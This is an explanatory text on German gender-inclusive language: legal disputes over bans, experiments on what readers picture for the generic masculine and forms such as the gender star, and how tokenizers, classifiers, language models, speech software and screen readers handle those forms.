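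Both sides appeal to freedom of expression. Bavaria's government defended its ban as a way to keep public debate open, arguing that ideological language shuts people out. Critics answered that a government does not protect free speech by forbidding punctuation. Much of this dispute does not apply to ministries, because an official who writes a letter for the state is not expressing a personal opinion, and an employer may decide how official letters look. Weimer made the same distinction when he said that everyone may speak as they wish in private.

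Universities are harder to fit into this scheme because the constitution protects academic freedom. A rector's letter is official communication, but a rule that also covered a lecturer's article would need a much stronger justification. The same protection limits pressure to use inclusive language. In 2021 a student in Kassel complained publicly that he had lost marks for using the generic masculine, which is correct under the official spelling rules.

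Public broadcasters have comparable protection, because German constitutional law keeps the state from controlling their programmes. In March 2023 the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia nevertheless held a hearing on a bill to keep gendered language out of the programmes of the broadcaster WDR. Such a law would control which words journalists use on air, a far greater intrusion than a ministry's rule for its own letters. The linguist Katerina Stathi submitted an expert statement to the hearing, *Gendersprache-Vermeidungsgesetz WDR* (2023), that aimed to make an often emotional debate more factual.

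## What readers understand

Experiments can test two claims from the disputes over rules. Supporters of inclusive forms say that people who read "Lehrer" think of men, and the spelling council says that signs inside words make a text harder to understand. Psychologists have studied the first claim for decades but the second much less, and research on the readability of the gender star began only around 2021.

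These experiments have not settled the argument among linguists, partly because the two sides differ in their methods and basic assumptions, according to *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*. Even if Eisenberg is right that laboratory studies show only what a word can mean, a head teacher who writes to "alle Lehrer" needs to know whom the staff will think of.

### Whether the masculine brings men to mind

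Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known test, with speakers of English, French and German, in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as social workers walking through a station. They then read a second sentence saying that some of the women, or some of the men, had no coats on, and decided whether it was a sensible continuation of the first. If readers take the masculine plural "Sozialarbeiter" to cover everyone, they should accept both continuations equally often.

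In English, where "social workers" has no grammatical gender, readers' answers followed stereotypes. They readily accepted a mention of women after beauticians and of men after mechanics. French and German readers accepted men more readily than women whatever the occupation, even in jobs they associated with women. *Beyond She and He* (2025), a framework for research on pronouns, still describes this kind of task as a common way to find out whom readers have in mind. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) tried a version of it on language models in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*.

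Electrodes on the scalp record responses that readers cannot easily control. When a word does not fit the sentence, the voltage typically becomes more positive about 600 milliseconds later, a response called the P600. Misersky, Majid and Snijders (2019), in *Grammatical Gender in German Influences How Role Nouns Are Interpreted*, recorded a P600 when a mention of women followed a masculine noun such as "Studenten" and also when a mention of men followed a feminine noun such as "Studentinnen". Only men after the feminine also produced an earlier response, starting at 300 milliseconds. Readers seem to associate the masculine more with men, but to accept women after it more readily than they accept men after the feminine. With only twenty participants, the experiment was too small to show how readily they accept women after the masculine.

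*Early ERP indices of gender-biased processing elicited by generic masculine role nouns* (Glim, Körner and colleagues, 2023) compared the masculine with the paired form. The masculine biased early brain responses towards men, and the paired form biased them towards women. In Slovenian, where verbs show gender, researchers found a P600 at a feminine verb after both the masculine and a gender-balanced form, but it was smaller after the balanced form.

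Defenders of the generic masculine object that nobody reads such sentences in isolation, and in Eisenberg's theory context determines what a noun means. Patrick Rothermund and Fritz Strack tested the effect of context in two experiments with 200 native speakers each, which Bartsch (2024) summarises for the University of Würzburg in *Mitgemeint gleich mitgedacht?*. In the first, some participants read that the newsreaders ("Nachrichtensprecher") wore smart suits and dresses, while others read only that they wore smart clothes. Mentioning dresses removed the male bias. In the second, the researchers explained at the start that a circumflex after a noun meant that all genders were included, but the bias remained when participants then read about "Nachrichtensprecher^".

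So context can correct the male reading of the masculine, as Eisenberg says, but here the context almost mentioned women outright. Tenancy agreements and examination rules rarely give such strong clues. The circumflex result also counts against a popular compromise, the footnote stating that masculine nouns include women. Readers still thought of men even with a reminder at the noun itself, so a single footnote is unlikely to do better.

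*Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures* (2025) offers an explanation. Readers link a masculine noun more strongly with men, whom it always includes. They can consciously correct this first impression, but they tend not to make the effort unless the text would otherwise make no sense.

How readers interpret the masculine also depends on the noun. In an online experiment, German speakers filled gaps in short texts with first names, for instance in a story about a hairdresser who opens the salon on a Monday. They thought of women more often when the noun was plural or when the role was typical of women, such as "Kindergärtner" (nursery teacher). They were less likely to read nouns like "Programmierer" (programmer) and "Motorradfahrer" (biker) as including women, especially in the singular. Men were more likely than women to read the masculine as male only.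 This fits the difference between "Bürger" and "Präsident" in the press.

### What the other forms bring to mind

In 2001 Dagmar Stahlberg, Sabine Sczesny and Friederike Braun asked 90 people to list three celebrities from sport, politics, television and music, telling them it was a test of media knowledge. The requests used the generic masculine, the paired form or the capital I, and people named more women in response to the last two. With only about 30 people per wording, the size of the effect was very uncertain.

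Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, repeated the experiment in twelve laboratories, after publishing their predictions and planned analysis in advance. They added actors and writers to the list. They also added two wordings, the gender star and a neutral request for, say, three people in politics. The main analysis covers 2,697 people. Compared with the neutral request, the other wordings changed the number of women named as follows:

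| Wording of the request | Women named, compared with the neutral request |
|---|---|
| Generic masculine | 16% fewer |
| Paired form | 19% more |
| Gender star | 30% more |
| Capital I | 69% more |

The four original categories had room for twelve names, and people listed on average 2.5 women after the masculine, 3.6 after the paired form and 5.5 after the capital I. The difference between the masculine and the two older inclusive forms was 0.84 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another). That is large by the usual conventions and exceeds the 0.59 found in the original experiment. *Ladies First or Ladies Last* (Keith, Hartwig and Richter, 2022) had already found effects of 0.71 to 1.12 standard deviations with 344 people.

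Compared with the neutral request, the generic masculine shifts readers towards men about as much as the paired form shifts them towards women. Critics can therefore say that the paired form, like the star, pushes readers towards women and doesn't just remove a push towards men. Supporters can answer that people who receive a neutral request already think mostly of men. Participants judged men to be more present than women in every field except singing, where they saw rough equality. The right standard depends on the writer's purpose. An encyclopedia may want readers to picture a profession as it is, while an employer may hope that more women will apply.

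Some people took the wording literally. Twelve per cent of those who saw the masculine named no woman in any category, and eight per cent of those who saw the capital I named only women. Most people in both groups explained that they had understood the request that way. When Brohmer and colleagues left out 127 such people, the masculine no longer differed reliably from the neutral request, though the inclusive forms still led people to name more women than either. Leaving these people out makes the generic masculine look better because it removes the readers who took it to mean only men. They are roughly one reader in ten, which makes the masculine a poor choice for an official form.

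Female readers named one and a half times as many women as male readers did, and the three inclusive forms together raised the number by the same factor. The effect of the wording varied little with readers' political views or opinions on inclusive language, although the experiment was not designed to detect such small differences.

The sentence test also shows that the gender star biases readers towards women. In *Gender Representations Elicited by the Gender Star Form* (Körner, Abraham and colleagues, 2022), participants accepted men more often and more quickly than women after the masculine, even though they had been told it was meant generically. After the star, they accepted women more often than men, though this bias was somewhat smaller, and they were quicker to accept women in only the second of two studies. The paired form gave the most balanced result. *Examining the glottal stop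 as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* (Körner, Glim and Rummer, 2024) tested the spoken star, a short pause before the ending, in two experiments with 1,188 people in all. Listeners were also biased towards women. This is probably because the feminine ending makes the star form easy to mistake for the plain feminine.

Researchers have studied the star much more than the colon. Results for speech should apply to both, because they sound the same. In writing, the colon comes before the same feminine ending and is less conspicuous, so it probably biases readers towards thinking of women at least as strongly as the star does, but this is an untested guess.

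Results for the paired form vary by method. It produced the most balanced judgments in the sentence test and the smallest rise among the inclusive forms in the lists of celebrities, but it tilted early brain responses towards women. The order may contribute, because "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" puts the feminine form first.

French readers react in the same direction. In one experiment, people read a few lines about a meeting of members of one profession and then guessed how many of the attendees were women. They guessed higher after the paired form and the median-point form than after the masculine. The researchers also compared these guesses with what people generally believe about the share of women in each profession, which shows whether a form corrects a bias or creates one. By that standard, the inclusive forms removed or reduced a male bias for professions that people consider neutral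 or typically female.

Readers can still associate a gender-neutral noun with men or women. In *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics*, Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025) had 132 people label 116 German nouns for people as male, female or neither, leaving out nouns with an obvious feminine counterpart. The most frequent label was "neither" for 65 nouns, male for 39 and female for 11, with one tie. Everyone labelled "Gangster" male, although the word's meaning doesn't exclude women. The researchers chose nouns whose associations were likely to vary, so the proportions don't describe German vocabulary in general. But the results show why replacing a masculine noun with a neutral one may not change what readers picture.

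### Whether readers think of non-binary people

Most of these experiments count only men and women, so they can't show whether the star also makes readers think of people who are neither, as its inventors intended. Brohmer and colleagues note that their results leave this question open. Kurz and De Mulder tested it with the listing task in *A star is born?* (2023). Participants who read "Politiker*innen" instead of "Politiker" named more women but very few people who were neither men nor women.

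Zacharski and Ferstl (2023) obtained a more favourable result with pictures. Students saw a noun in the masculine, feminine or star form, immediately followed by a picture of a person perceived as male, female or non-binary, and decided whether the picture suited the noun. They had difficulty with pictures of women after masculine nouns. *The Readability of the Non-Binary Gender Star in German* (Zacharski, Kruppa and Ferstl, 2025) summarises the earlier study as finding that the star brought all genders to mind in a well-balanced way.

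The two findings are compatible. Few people can name a non-binary politician, so a list of the celebrities they name is weak evidence of whom they would accept as non-binary. The picture test measures acceptance, which is easier than thinking of a non-binary person unprompted. It also depends on people's appearance, which doesn't show their gender identity.

Non-binary readers hardly appear in the research. Only 17 of the 2,697 people in the large celebrity experiment gave a gender other than male or female. Löhr's surveys, in which queer respondents preferred the generic masculine to paired forms, are a better guide to what non-binary readers want, but they measure opinions rather than what comes to mind during reading.

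### Reading speed and comprehension

A sign inside a word could slow readers as they recognise the word, work out the sentence or follow the whole text. Zacharski and colleagues tested word recognition. They showed 97 students under 30 and 80 non-students aged 30 to 80 a series of 240 letter strings, half of them invented, and asked them to decide as quickly as possible whether each was a German word. The real words included 72 nouns for people, a third of them in the star form. Some invented strings also contained an asterisk, as in "Flise*rmin", so participants couldn't use the sign to identify real words.

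The students recognised words like "Biolog*in" as quickly as "Biologe" or "Biologin" (biologist). The older group was slower with the star, and the delay grew with age, but it disappeared during the roughly twenty-minute session. Attitudes to inclusive language did not affect speed. Polls find that only about a quarter of Germans favour the star, but only five of the 177 participants rejected almost all the star forms as German words, so evidently many people who dislike the form can still read it.

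This test showed each noun alone, without an article, so participants did not have to read forms like "der*die Biolog*in", which are the hardest part of the gender star.

The results for whole texts are less favorable to supporters of gender-inclusive language. In 2021, Friedrich and colleagues had students rate texts. According to Zacharski and colleagues, the students found a text with mostly plural gender stars as comprehensible as the masculine version, but found a text with more singular stars harder. Because these texts were about different subjects, psychologists at the Technical University of Braunschweig then compared three versions each of a first-aid text and an explanation of kabaddi, a contact sport. One version used only the masculine, one used plural stars wherever possible, and one used singular stars wherever possible.

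| Compared with the masculine version | First aid (133 readers) | Kabaddi (110 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated comprehensibility, plural stars | Slightly lower | No reliable difference |
| Rated comprehensibility, singular stars | Clearly lower | Lower |
| Time that readers reported needing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Answers to questions about the content | Not tested | No reliable difference |

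In every experiment where they were asked, readers said that singular stars make a text harder. Their reading times and answers were no worse, but those measures are weak. Readers timed themselves, and the five questions about kabaddi did not form a reliable test, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Readers also found both star versions less attractive in the first-aid experiment, but not in the kabaddi one.

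The researchers also made the texts harder than a sensible writer would, by replacing every masculine noun mechanically. The singular version of the first-aid text had 65 phrases with a star. The changes affected roughly 6 per cent of the first-aid text and 9 per cent of the kabaddi text, whereas about one per cent of words in ordinary press reports would need changing. The results are a good reason to avoid "der*die" and prefer the plural, but a weak reason to ban "Bürger*innen" from a letter that uses it twice.

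Most older forms do not measurably hinder readers. In the studies that Zacharski and colleagues review, readers did not rate texts with paired forms or neutral wording as harder. In an eye-tracking experiment, neutral nouns took extra effort only in the early stages of reading. Texts with the capital I took longer to read, and readers rated texts with slashes as less readable. The spelling council accepts slashes but not the star, whose plural lowered ratings in only one of three experiments.

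Practice seems to help with other forms too. Gygax and Gesto found in 2007 that French readers slowed down at the first inclusive forms in a text but read later ones as fast as masculine forms. Friedrich, Muselick and Heise tested the spoken pause in a video lecture in 2022 and found no loss of comprehensibility. Researchers in Sweden found that "hen" did not make a text harder to follow.

The council worries especially about people who are still learning to read and write, but there is little evidence about weak readers. Nearly all participants in Braunschweig had a school certificate that qualifies for higher education, and nearly all those in the first-aid experiment spoke German at or near native level. When the researchers excluded the few less fluent speakers, the disadvantage of the plural star in the first-aid text was no longer statistically significant. Those few may have had most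 of the trouble, but the smaller sample could also explain the change.

Learners of German are in a similar position. *Resolving conflicts during sentence processing in L1 and L2* (2026), an eye-tracking study of native and non-native readers, notes that second-language research has dealt almost entirely with grammatical gender and has largely ignored how learners combine a word's gender with what they know about the people it describes. To understand "Leser*innen", a learner has to know both the feminine ending and what the star means. The council's concern about such readers is plausible, but researchers have barely tested it.

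### Objections to the experiments

Several German critics regard the research as weak. Worldcrunch's *A cold German takedown of gender inclusive language* quotes Tomas Kubelik, an expert on German, who argues that the questions prompt participants to think about biological sex. This criticism is fair for the sentence test, in which the second sentence always mentions men or women. The celebrity lists avoid this problem better, since participants believed that the survey was about the media. Brohmer and colleagues found in a preliminary study that people named different celebrities if they first had to estimate the share of women in a field, so the researchers asked for that estimate after the lists.

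A version of Kubelik's objection still applies to the inclusive forms. A participant who sees "Politiker*innen" may guess that the researchers want to see some women and answer accordingly. Brohmer and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish such deliberate thinking from an automatic association. This is less of a concern with the generic masculine because it is the ordinary form and attracts no attention.

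The best experiments take the influence of stereotypes and role models into account, though the philosopher Philipp Hübl says that most do not. Gygax and colleagues varied the stereotypes and found the male bias in French and German regardless. Brohmer and colleagues adjusted for participants' estimates of how many women there were in each field, and the effect of the wording remained almost as large, though it was weaker in fields where people expected more women.

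The linguist Franz Rainer argues that the male bias is usually small and that context almost eliminates it. The sentence about suits and dresses supports his claim about context, at least when the context points to women. Whether the bias is small depends on the task, since the effects in the celebrity experiments were large.

Small samples are a weakness of the older work, but the celebrity effect grew when Brohmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirty times as many people. Other replications have been less clear. In *Revisiting gender-fair language and stereotypes*, Schunack and Binanzer (2022) asked German speakers to estimate the proportions of men and women in various occupations and found effects mainly for nouns that people associate with women. In their review of earlier work, Körner, Glim and Rummer list a 1998 experiment by a different Rothermund as an exception to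 the male bias. Overall, the evidence strongly supports a male bias, but it does not give a single figure for its size that holds for every noun and sentence.

One experiment with 517 German speakers suggests that inclusive language in a text can affect how readers solve a problem afterwards. Participants read a short text about expertise, either in inclusive language or in the generic masculine, and then a riddle that makes sense only if a specialist is a woman. Of those who had read the inclusive text, 44 per cent solved the riddle, against 33 per cent of the others. Most people in both groups still failed to think of a woman.

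Brohmer and colleagues also describe experiments on job advertisements and job titles. Female American students felt less motivated to pursue a job when the advertisement used only masculine pronouns. Primary school girls were less interested in typically male jobs when the title was in the generic masculine than when it was a paired form. In another experiment, people considered men more suitable than women for senior posts if the job title was masculine, but not if it was a paired form. Other researchers have questioned this last finding. Participants in these experiments gave opinions about jobs they were not applying for, which is weaker evidence than a change in applications or appointments.

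Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2021) found that women did better at mathematics when addressed in gender-fair language than when addressed in the masculine. The wording in the study addressed readers directly, as an exam or a form does, so the result may not carry over to a news report about "Lehrer" in general.

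## How software splits, interprets and speaks the forms

The experiments on readers show whom people have in mind when they read "Lehrer" or "Lehrer*innen". With a language model, researchers can measure how likely "Männer" (men), "Frauen" (women) or "xier" is to follow a particular noun, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. These probabilities depend partly on how the software splits the words beforehand.

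### Tokens

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GBERT, a small German model, has a list of about 31,000 tokens, while mDeBERTa, which covers many languages, has about 250,000. Developers often build such a list by byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text, so common words end up as single tokens while rare words stay in pieces.

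The splits below are only an illustration, since each model divides words in its own way:

| Written form | Possible tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lehrerinnen | Lehrer + innen | 2 |
| Lehrer*innen | Lehrer + * + innen | 3 |
| er | er | 1 |
| xier | x + ier | 2 |

A model calculates the probability of a word with several tokens by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose that after "Dier Tierarzt*in sagte, dass" (the vet said that) a model gives "er" a probability of 0.3, "x" a probability of 0.0001, and "ier" after "x" a probability of 0.1. "Xier" then has a probability of 0.00001, so "er" is 30,000 times as likely. Most of this difference comes from the first token, because German sentences hardly ever continue with an "x" at this point. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify this kind of splitting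 as one reason why models have trouble with English neopronouns such as "xe".

The star form is an easier case because all its pieces are common. The star is the only token that is hard to predict, and "innen" is almost certain to follow it. But the word has the same ending as the ordinary feminine plural, which may bias a model towards reading it as referring to women, as it does human readers.

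### Signs that have other meanings

The star, colon and underscore have other functions in computing, and these can spoil an inclusive text even when no language model is involved.

Many chatbots and websites use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a pair of asterisks puts the words between them in italics. If someone types `Lehrer*innen und Schüler*innen`, a program that follows the usual Markdown rules removes both asterisks and prints "innen und Schüler" in italics. The text then reads "Lehrerinnen und Schülerinnen", the feminine plural. A single asterisk stays in the text because it is not part of a pair. Writers can prevent the mistake by typing a backslash before each asterisk. Underscores also mark italics, but under the usual rules an underscore inside a word stays as typed.

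Searching for the star is awkward too. In regular expressions, a notation that programmers use for search patterns, a star means that the preceding character may occur any number of times, including zero. The pattern `Lehrer*innen` therefore finds the feminine "Lehrerinnen" and misses the form with the star. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023) lists a pattern for each German form. Its pattern for the star, `\w+\*innen`, matches a run of letters, a literal star and then "innen". It misses the singular "Lehrer*in", and no pattern of this kind can find "Lehrkraft", which contains no sign to look for.

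In many search tools, a colon separates the name of a field from the search term, as in "author:Müller". Such a tool may treat "Lehrer:innen" as a search for "innen" in a field called "Lehrer". Windows allows underscores in file names, but not stars or colons.

All these faults are easy to fix once someone notices them. The Markdown fault is the easiest to miss, because the result is correct German that refers only to women.

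### When a reworded text gets a different label

Text classifiers sort texts into categories, for example to find abusive comments on a website. If a classifier puts a text in a different category because the writer used a colon, people who write inclusively are treated differently for saying the same thing.

Waldis, Birrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Lou Dataset*, tested how often this happens. They took 200 texts from each of three German collections, one of statements on political questions and two of social media comments. Each text contained at least one gendered word for a person. The classifiers had seven tasks, such as deciding whether a writer supported or opposed a proposal, or whether a comment was toxic.

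The researchers produced six versions of every text, 3,600 in all, using the paired form, the star, the colon, the underscore, neutral rewording and the de-e system. For example, "Die Konsumenten müssen gut begleitet werden" (consumers need good support) became "Die Konsument*innen" with the star and "Die konsumierende Zielgruppe" (the consuming target group) in neutral wording. A program made the colon and underscore versions by replacing the star, so these three differ only in the sign.

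The rewording was hard for people. Eight amateurs with moderate experience of inclusive language wrote the first 1,200 versions, with suggestions from a software tool, and a professional proofreader had to correct 16.9 per cent of them. The share was 31 per cent for star forms in social media comments. Some amateurs left "ein" unchanged where the star form needs "ein*e", and others wrote "Studenten*innen", which keeps the masculine plural ending before the star. The published texts aren't free of errors either. In the de-e version of a comment about Donald Trump's weak opponent, the word for "his" became the neutral "ens", although it refers to Trump.

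Waldis and colleagues tested 16 models. They trained ten smaller ones on the original texts, without any inclusive versions, and gave the other six only written instructions. Those six were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and two German adaptations of Llama 3 named SauerkrautLM.

Rewording the texts changed 4.6 per cent of the labels on average. The highest rate was 10.9 per cent, for judging whether comments with the gender colon were toxic. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the average score for a task, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed by between −1 and +4 points. Paired forms and signs usually improved the score slightly, while neutral rewording and the de-e system more often lowered it. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between their results on original and reworded texts.

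Someone choosing a classifier can therefore still rely on tests with ordinary German, but this does not help a person whose comment the classifier removes. The label changes mostly affected borderline cases. Among the smaller models, average certainty about the original text was 90.6 per cent where the label later changed and 95.7 per cent where it did not.

The 4.6 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for rewordings unrelated to gender, since classifiers can react to small changes of any kind. The comparison between signs is more informative, because the underscore changed fewer labels than the star or the colon in most types of model, although the words and their meaning were the same. Waldis and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the surface form of words. Their results are out of date for chatbots, but small classifiers like these are cheap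 to run, and a website that still uses one would do well to test it on inclusive comments.

### Men, women or people

Bartl and colleagues tested which gender a language model associates with nouns for people. They adapted a French experiment in which readers judge whether a second sentence fits the first. The German model was Leo Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters (numbers learned in training). In one example, the first sentence says that some vets were waiting on the steps, and the second begins "Es war offensichtlich, dass einige" (it was obvious that some). The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "Männer", "Frauen" or "Personen" (people).

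The study used ten occupations, each in eight forms: the masculine, the feminine, the paired form in both orders, the capital I, the colon, the star and the underscore. With 44 pairs of sentences and three possible continuations, this gave 10,560 probabilities.

"Männer" was the most likely continuation after every form, even the plain feminine "Tierärztinnen" (women vets). All the inclusive forms made "Frauen" and "Personen" more likely than the masculine did. Of these, the star had the largest effect on "Frauen", and "Personen" never overtook "Frauen". The star therefore shifted the model's predictions towards women rather than people of any gender, which is also how many human readers respond to it.

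The high probability of "Männer" is weaker evidence of male bias than it looks. A reader who understood "Tierärztinnen" would not go on to mention men among them, so the model's preference must partly reflect how often "einige Männer" appears in German text. The changes in probability from one form to another are better evidence of how the model handles the forms than the ranking of the three words.

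English models matched the gender of the noun far more reliably in the same test. But after neutral nouns such as "athletes", the largest English model, Qwen2.5, gave "men" three times the probability of "women". Bartl and colleagues describe the bias as much stronger in German, but Qwen2.5 has 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the German model, so the difference may be due to size as well as language.

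The male preference was also much weaker when the German model wrote its own continuations. In a pilot with 160 items, it referred again to the people from the first sentence in 100 cases. After inclusive forms it mostly used neutral words, and after paired forms it tended to write another pair. It often repeated the noun, which Bartl and colleagues suggest as one reason for the difference. A single researcher labelled these continuations, so the pilot is only a first indication.

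Some researchers hope to use models in place of human participants, at least when they prepare an experiment. Lang and colleagues tested this with the 116 German nouns that 132 people had labelled as male, female or neither. Each noun had received 33 human labels, so the researchers asked each of three models for 33 labels as well. The table shows how many nouns had each label as the most frequent one:

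| Rater | Male | Neither | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (one tie) | 39 | 65 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 69 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36 | 67 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 111 | 0 | 5 |

The two larger models came close to the human totals, while the smallest was useless. But the larger models' answers varied far too little. People were unanimous on only two nouns, whereas the models gave the same answer all 33 times for most nouns. The models also rarely called an association weak, though people often did.

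This is partly because Lang and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer almost every time. The 33 runs therefore come close to one answer repeated 33 times. A researcher could use such a model to find nouns with a strong male or female association, but it would be a poor guide to how much readers differ, which researchers need to know when deciding how many participants to recruit.

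### Keeping to a person's pronoun

A person who goes by "xier" needs a writer to use the pronoun again in later sentences. Mewes and colleagues built their German test, GRUFF, to measure whether language models can do this. It has 60 pairs of people, each consisting of someone with an occupation and a second person, such as a vet and an owner. The nouns appear in four systems:

| Noun | Pronoun in the main test |
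|---|---|
| der Tierarzt | er |
| die Tierärztin | sie |
| de Tierarzte | en |
| dier Tierarzt*in | xier |

Each occupation has four sentences with a gap, one for each grammatical case, for 240 in total. In "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that ___ does not work at weekends), the right answer is "sie". The researchers could add a sentence that introduces the person with a pronoun, and then up to five sentences about somebody else. This gives more than seven million possible texts, so they tested random samples.

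The models did not write anything. The researchers put each of the four pronouns into the gap in turn and calculated a score for the resulting text:

S = (1/n) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens, and P(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Logarithms turn the product of the probabilities into a sum, and a score closer to zero means a more likely text. The pronoun with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This formula suits models that predict each token from the ones before it. For models that fill gaps using the words on both sides, the researchers hid each token in turn and averaged the logarithms of the hidden tokens' probabilities.

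They divided by n because a plain sum would penalise pronouns with more tokens. However, averaging can favour those pronouns. Suppose a text has ten tokens whose log probabilities add up to −30, an average of −3. If another pronoun adds one easily predicted token with a log probability of −0.1, the total is −30.1 over eleven tokens. The average rises to about −2.7, so the text scores better merely because its pronoun is split in two. Bartl and colleagues counted only the first token of a split word to avoid this effect.

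Mewes and colleagues tested seven models. Four of them, GBERT-base, GBERT-large, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa-base, fill gaps in a text and have between 110 and 340 million parameters. The other three, SauerkrautLM 8B, SauerkrautLM 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, predict the next token and have 8 or 70 billion parameters.

Without an introductory sentence, the models almost always used "er" for "der Tierarzt" and "sie" for "die Tierärztin". They almost never used "xier" or "en" for either of the neutral nouns, although the researchers accepted both pronouns. The models could repeat a neopronoun from an introductory sentence, but they evidently don't reliably associate "dier Tierarzt*in" with any neutral pronoun.

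Introducing a second person caused far more trouble, and a single sentence about that person was enough to reduce accuracy sharply. In one example, the vet needs coffee because "sie" got up early, and then the owner is full because "xier" has just eaten a large meal. A third sentence, about the vet, has the gap to fill. It also repeats "Die Tierärztin", which points to "sie" by itself, so a model could fill the gap correctly without the earlier sentences. The extra sentences therefore reduced accuracy in cases where the models needed no context.

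| Pronoun | Correct answers with an introduction and 0 to 5 sentences about someone else |
|---|---|
| er | 66.5% |
| sie | 63.2% |
| xier | 66.7% |
| en | 23.5% |

In most errors, the model chose the pronoun of the other person in the text. This mistake made up 72 per cent of Llama's errors after one extra sentence and 84 per cent after five. The three large models got worse with each added sentence, while the small gap-filling models got worse at first and then recovered slightly. Three German speakers, one of them new to neopronouns, filled 600 of these gaps without a mistake.

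Models fail on "xier" without an introduction, so its average, which hides large differences between results, does not mean that they handle it as well as "er". "En" did no better than a random choice among four pronouns. The noun system was not the cause, because "en" scored 23.5 per cent with "de Tierarzte" and 23.3 per cent with "dier Tierarzt*in". Mewes and colleagues suspect that the cause is tokenization. "En" is the ending of many German verbs and the start of the prefix "ent-", so models have often processed these two letters, but hardly ever as a pronoun. "Xier" looks like nothing else in German, which may make it easier to copy. The averaging may also have favoured "xier" if the models split it into several tokens. The association that promotes "en" chose it partly because it resembles ordinary German pronouns, but that resemblance may be a drawback for software.

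Occupational stereotypes had a weaker effect than in English. The models sometimes chose "ihn" (him) for a hairdresser or "sie" (her) for a stockbroker when the noun required another pronoun, but these preferences differed between grammatical cases and between most models. The models did about equally well with "er" (he) and "sie" (she), whereas English models do better with "he" than with "she". German marks gender on both the article and the noun, which probably helps the models.

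GRUFF does not show what current chatbots can do. It tested older, mostly small models, none of which reasons step by step before answering, and made them choose between four pronouns. A chatbot writing freely could repeat "dier Tierarzt*in" and avoid the pronoun altogether. Results for English give some reason for optimism. Tang and colleagues tested five models in July 2025 on sentences that followed a statement such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself". GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet used every neopronoun correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas the models in the original 2023 version of the test had averaged under 8 per cent.

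In an English test, DeepSeek-V3 was right only 46.5 per cent of the time with "xe" and 1.4 per cent with "e", but it reached 92.6 and 90.9 per cent after seeing a few worked examples. A user who wants a German model to write "xier" or "en" would therefore probably do better to give it a few sample sentences as well as naming the pronoun. However, the English test did not include texts about more than one person, which caused the most errors in German.

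### Speaking and hearing the sign

Before it produces any sound, text-to-speech software usually writes out numbers and abbreviations, decides how to handle symbols, and works out how to pronounce each word. If it drops the star in "Lehrer*innen", listeners hear the feminine "Lehrerinnen". If it reads the star aloud, they hear "Lehrer Sternchen innen". They hear the inclusive form only if the software pronounces the star as a glottal stop, the short pause that speakers make.

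German speech software already needs the glottal stop for ordinary words, so a developer can write a rule that pronounces a sign between a letter and "in" or "innen" as a glottal stop. The rule fails for "der*die" and "gute*r", where the program has to work out the complete masculine and feminine forms and say both.

Speech recognition has the opposite task and less information to work with. A recogniser weighs how well a candidate text fits the sound against how likely that text is in the language. In speech, "Lehrer*innen" and "Lehrerinnen" differ only by the pause, and the second is far more common in writing. In the press texts that Ochs and Rüdiger counted, plain feminine nouns were about twenty times as frequent as nouns with a star, colon or underscore. If the speaker hurries or the recording is noisy, a recogniser will therefore tend to write the feminine plural, so that subtitles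 or minutes show a speech to all teachers as a speech to women teachers.

Even a speech recogniser that detects the pause cannot determine from the audio which sign to write, because the star, the colon and the underscore sound the same. Someone has to choose one in the settings. Paired forms avoid both difficulties because "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" is spoken as it is written.

### Screen readers

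Screen readers speak the text on a screen or send it to a braille display, and many blind people depend on them. Writers often choose the colon because they believe it suits screen readers better than the star. Humboldt University's recommendation *Empfehlung zu einer barriereärmeren Alternative zum Gender-Sternchen* calls the colon a less obstructive alternative, and Hochschule Fulda's *Gender and diversity* explains that many screen readers turn it into a pause similar to a glottal stop.

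According to HAW Hamburg's *Argumentationspapier Gendern mit Stern oder Doppelpunkt*, most speech programs read the star aloud, as in "Lehrer-Sternchen-Innen", and treat the colon as a short pause. But the pause is sometimes so long that the word seems to be over. Kultur inklusiv's *Merkblatt gendergerecht barrierearm schreiben*, a Swiss leaflet, warns that listeners can even mistake it for the end of the sentence. It also reports that most programs say the underscore's name, so "Tänzer_innen" (dancers) becomes "Tänzer Unterstrich innen".

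The German federal office that monitors the accessibility of public websites and software also published a recommendation on inclusive and accessible language, *Empfehlung zu gendergerechter, digital barrierefreier Sprache* (Koehler and Wahl, 2021). A statement by the university equality officers' association, on the website of Universität Freiburg, cites a comparison of the star and the colon in JAWS and NVDA, the most common screen readers. Each program gave the same result for both signs, which weakens the main reason for preferring the colon. This finding does not necessarily contradict the Hamburg paper, because what a listener hears depends on the program and on which signs the user has set it to read.

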